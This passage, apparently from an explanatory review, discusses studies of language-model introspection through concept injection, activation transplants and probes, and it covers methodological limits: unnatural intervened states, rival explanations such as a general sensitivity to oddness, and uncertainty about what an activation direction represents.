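Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, changed the task so that a model was less likely to pass by just saying yes. They injected a vector at one of ten places in the text, or nowhere, and asked the model where the injection was. Three small open models found the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The models also named a place in 11% to 37% of runs with no injection.

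To find out how the models did this, Zou and colleagues transplanted activity between altered and unaltered runs with the same text. A small group of attention heads, which move information between places in a text, affected whether a model reported any change. One or two other heads affected which place it named. When the two sets of heads received activity from injections in different places, the model usually named the place where the injection had produced the second set's activity.

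*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability in eight open models. In 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' reports separated the two no better than chance, with a score of 0.5007. Yet a probe trained on the internal activity of two of the models detected whether an intervention had occurred with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so that activity contained information missing from the reports. One model never changed its yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence dropped after an intervention.

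Model size probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Zou and colleagues' models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and Ferrara's had up to 15 billion. A more likely reason is that Zou and colleagues selected the injection strength and the concepts that each model detected best, so their results show what a model can do in favourable conditions rather than how well it usually monitors itself.

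### States that the system never enters

An objection to all these experiments is that they may create states that never occur otherwise. In the absolute-value network, setting the activities to 2 and 3 does produce an output of 5, but that state is impossible in ordinary use because one unit is always zero. Lindsey accepts that injections put a model in an unnatural situation and that it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary ones.

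Part of the problem is geometric. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a model's states for different beliefs can lie on curved surfaces. A straight line between two such states can leave the surface, just as a straight tunnel between two cities goes underground. The states in between may produce behaviour that fits neither belief.

Repeating an intervention in 1,000 exact copies does not help, because every copy enters the same unnatural state. Varying the intervention can help. Researchers can use many donors, transplant whole states that occurred naturally (as in the last row of the first table), or try smaller changes and check whether the results still look like ordinary states.

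### Rival explanations of the same effect

An intervention can distinguish between explanations that fit a system's ordinary answers equally well. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, describe a simple case where the chance of a yes is the square of a hidden number ξ. If the system says yes 49% of the time, ξ could be 0.7 or −0.7, and no number of further answers will settle which. Suppose an experimenter adds 0.1 to ξ. The chance of a yes becomes 0.8² = 64% if ξ was 0.7, and (−0.6)² = 36% if it was −0.7. A hundred reruns of the altered system would almost certainly be enough to tell which.

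This works only if the experimenter knows that the intervention adds 0.1. If it might subtract 0.1, both values of ξ are possible again. Romeijn and Williamson stress that the experimenter must already know how the system behaves after an intervention. In a language model, researchers know exactly which numbers they changed, but they may not know how the change affected the hidden quantity they are studying.

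An intervention may also fail to rule out rival explanations. For the tiny XOR network, two accounts both passed tests that altered its states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, see this problem in concept injection. A model that reports an injection might be monitoring its own thoughts, or it might just be reacting to anything unusual. Either way, we would expect more reports of injection in altered runs than in unaltered ones.

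Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of run, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original task, often classified these runs as injections. They still could not tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. More runs of the original two kinds would not have revealed this confusion. The result fits a general sensitivity to oddness, though it doesn't prove that the models cannot monitor themselves.

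Even perfect performance on all three kinds of run would leave some doubt. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could report injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeded some threshold. To rule out such a mechanism, researchers have to trace how the system produces its report, as Zou and colleagues began to do with their transplants.

### What a state means

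Researchers can show that a state affects a model's output without knowing what the state represents. Suppose that pushing a model's activity along some direction makes it output that Paris is not in France. The direction might represent truth, what most people believe or what is easy to verify online. Repeating the test with the same sentence cannot distinguish these interpretations, because "Paris is in France" is true, widely believed and easy to verify. Researchers would need statements for which the interpretations differ, such as a true claim that most people reject. Exact copies make it easy to test many such statements from the same starting point, but researchers still have to think of the possible interpretations.

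The concept vectors raise the same question. Lindsey made the one for bread from a model that was about to talk about bread, so it might represent thinking about bread or preparing to say the word. In another experiment, Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while writing out an unrelated sentence, and compared their activity with the vector for "aquariums". In Opus 4.1, the match rose in the middle layers and returned to normal by the last one, just before the network chooses a word. The pattern can therefore occur when the model is not about to say the word, which counts against the idea that it represents preparing to say it.
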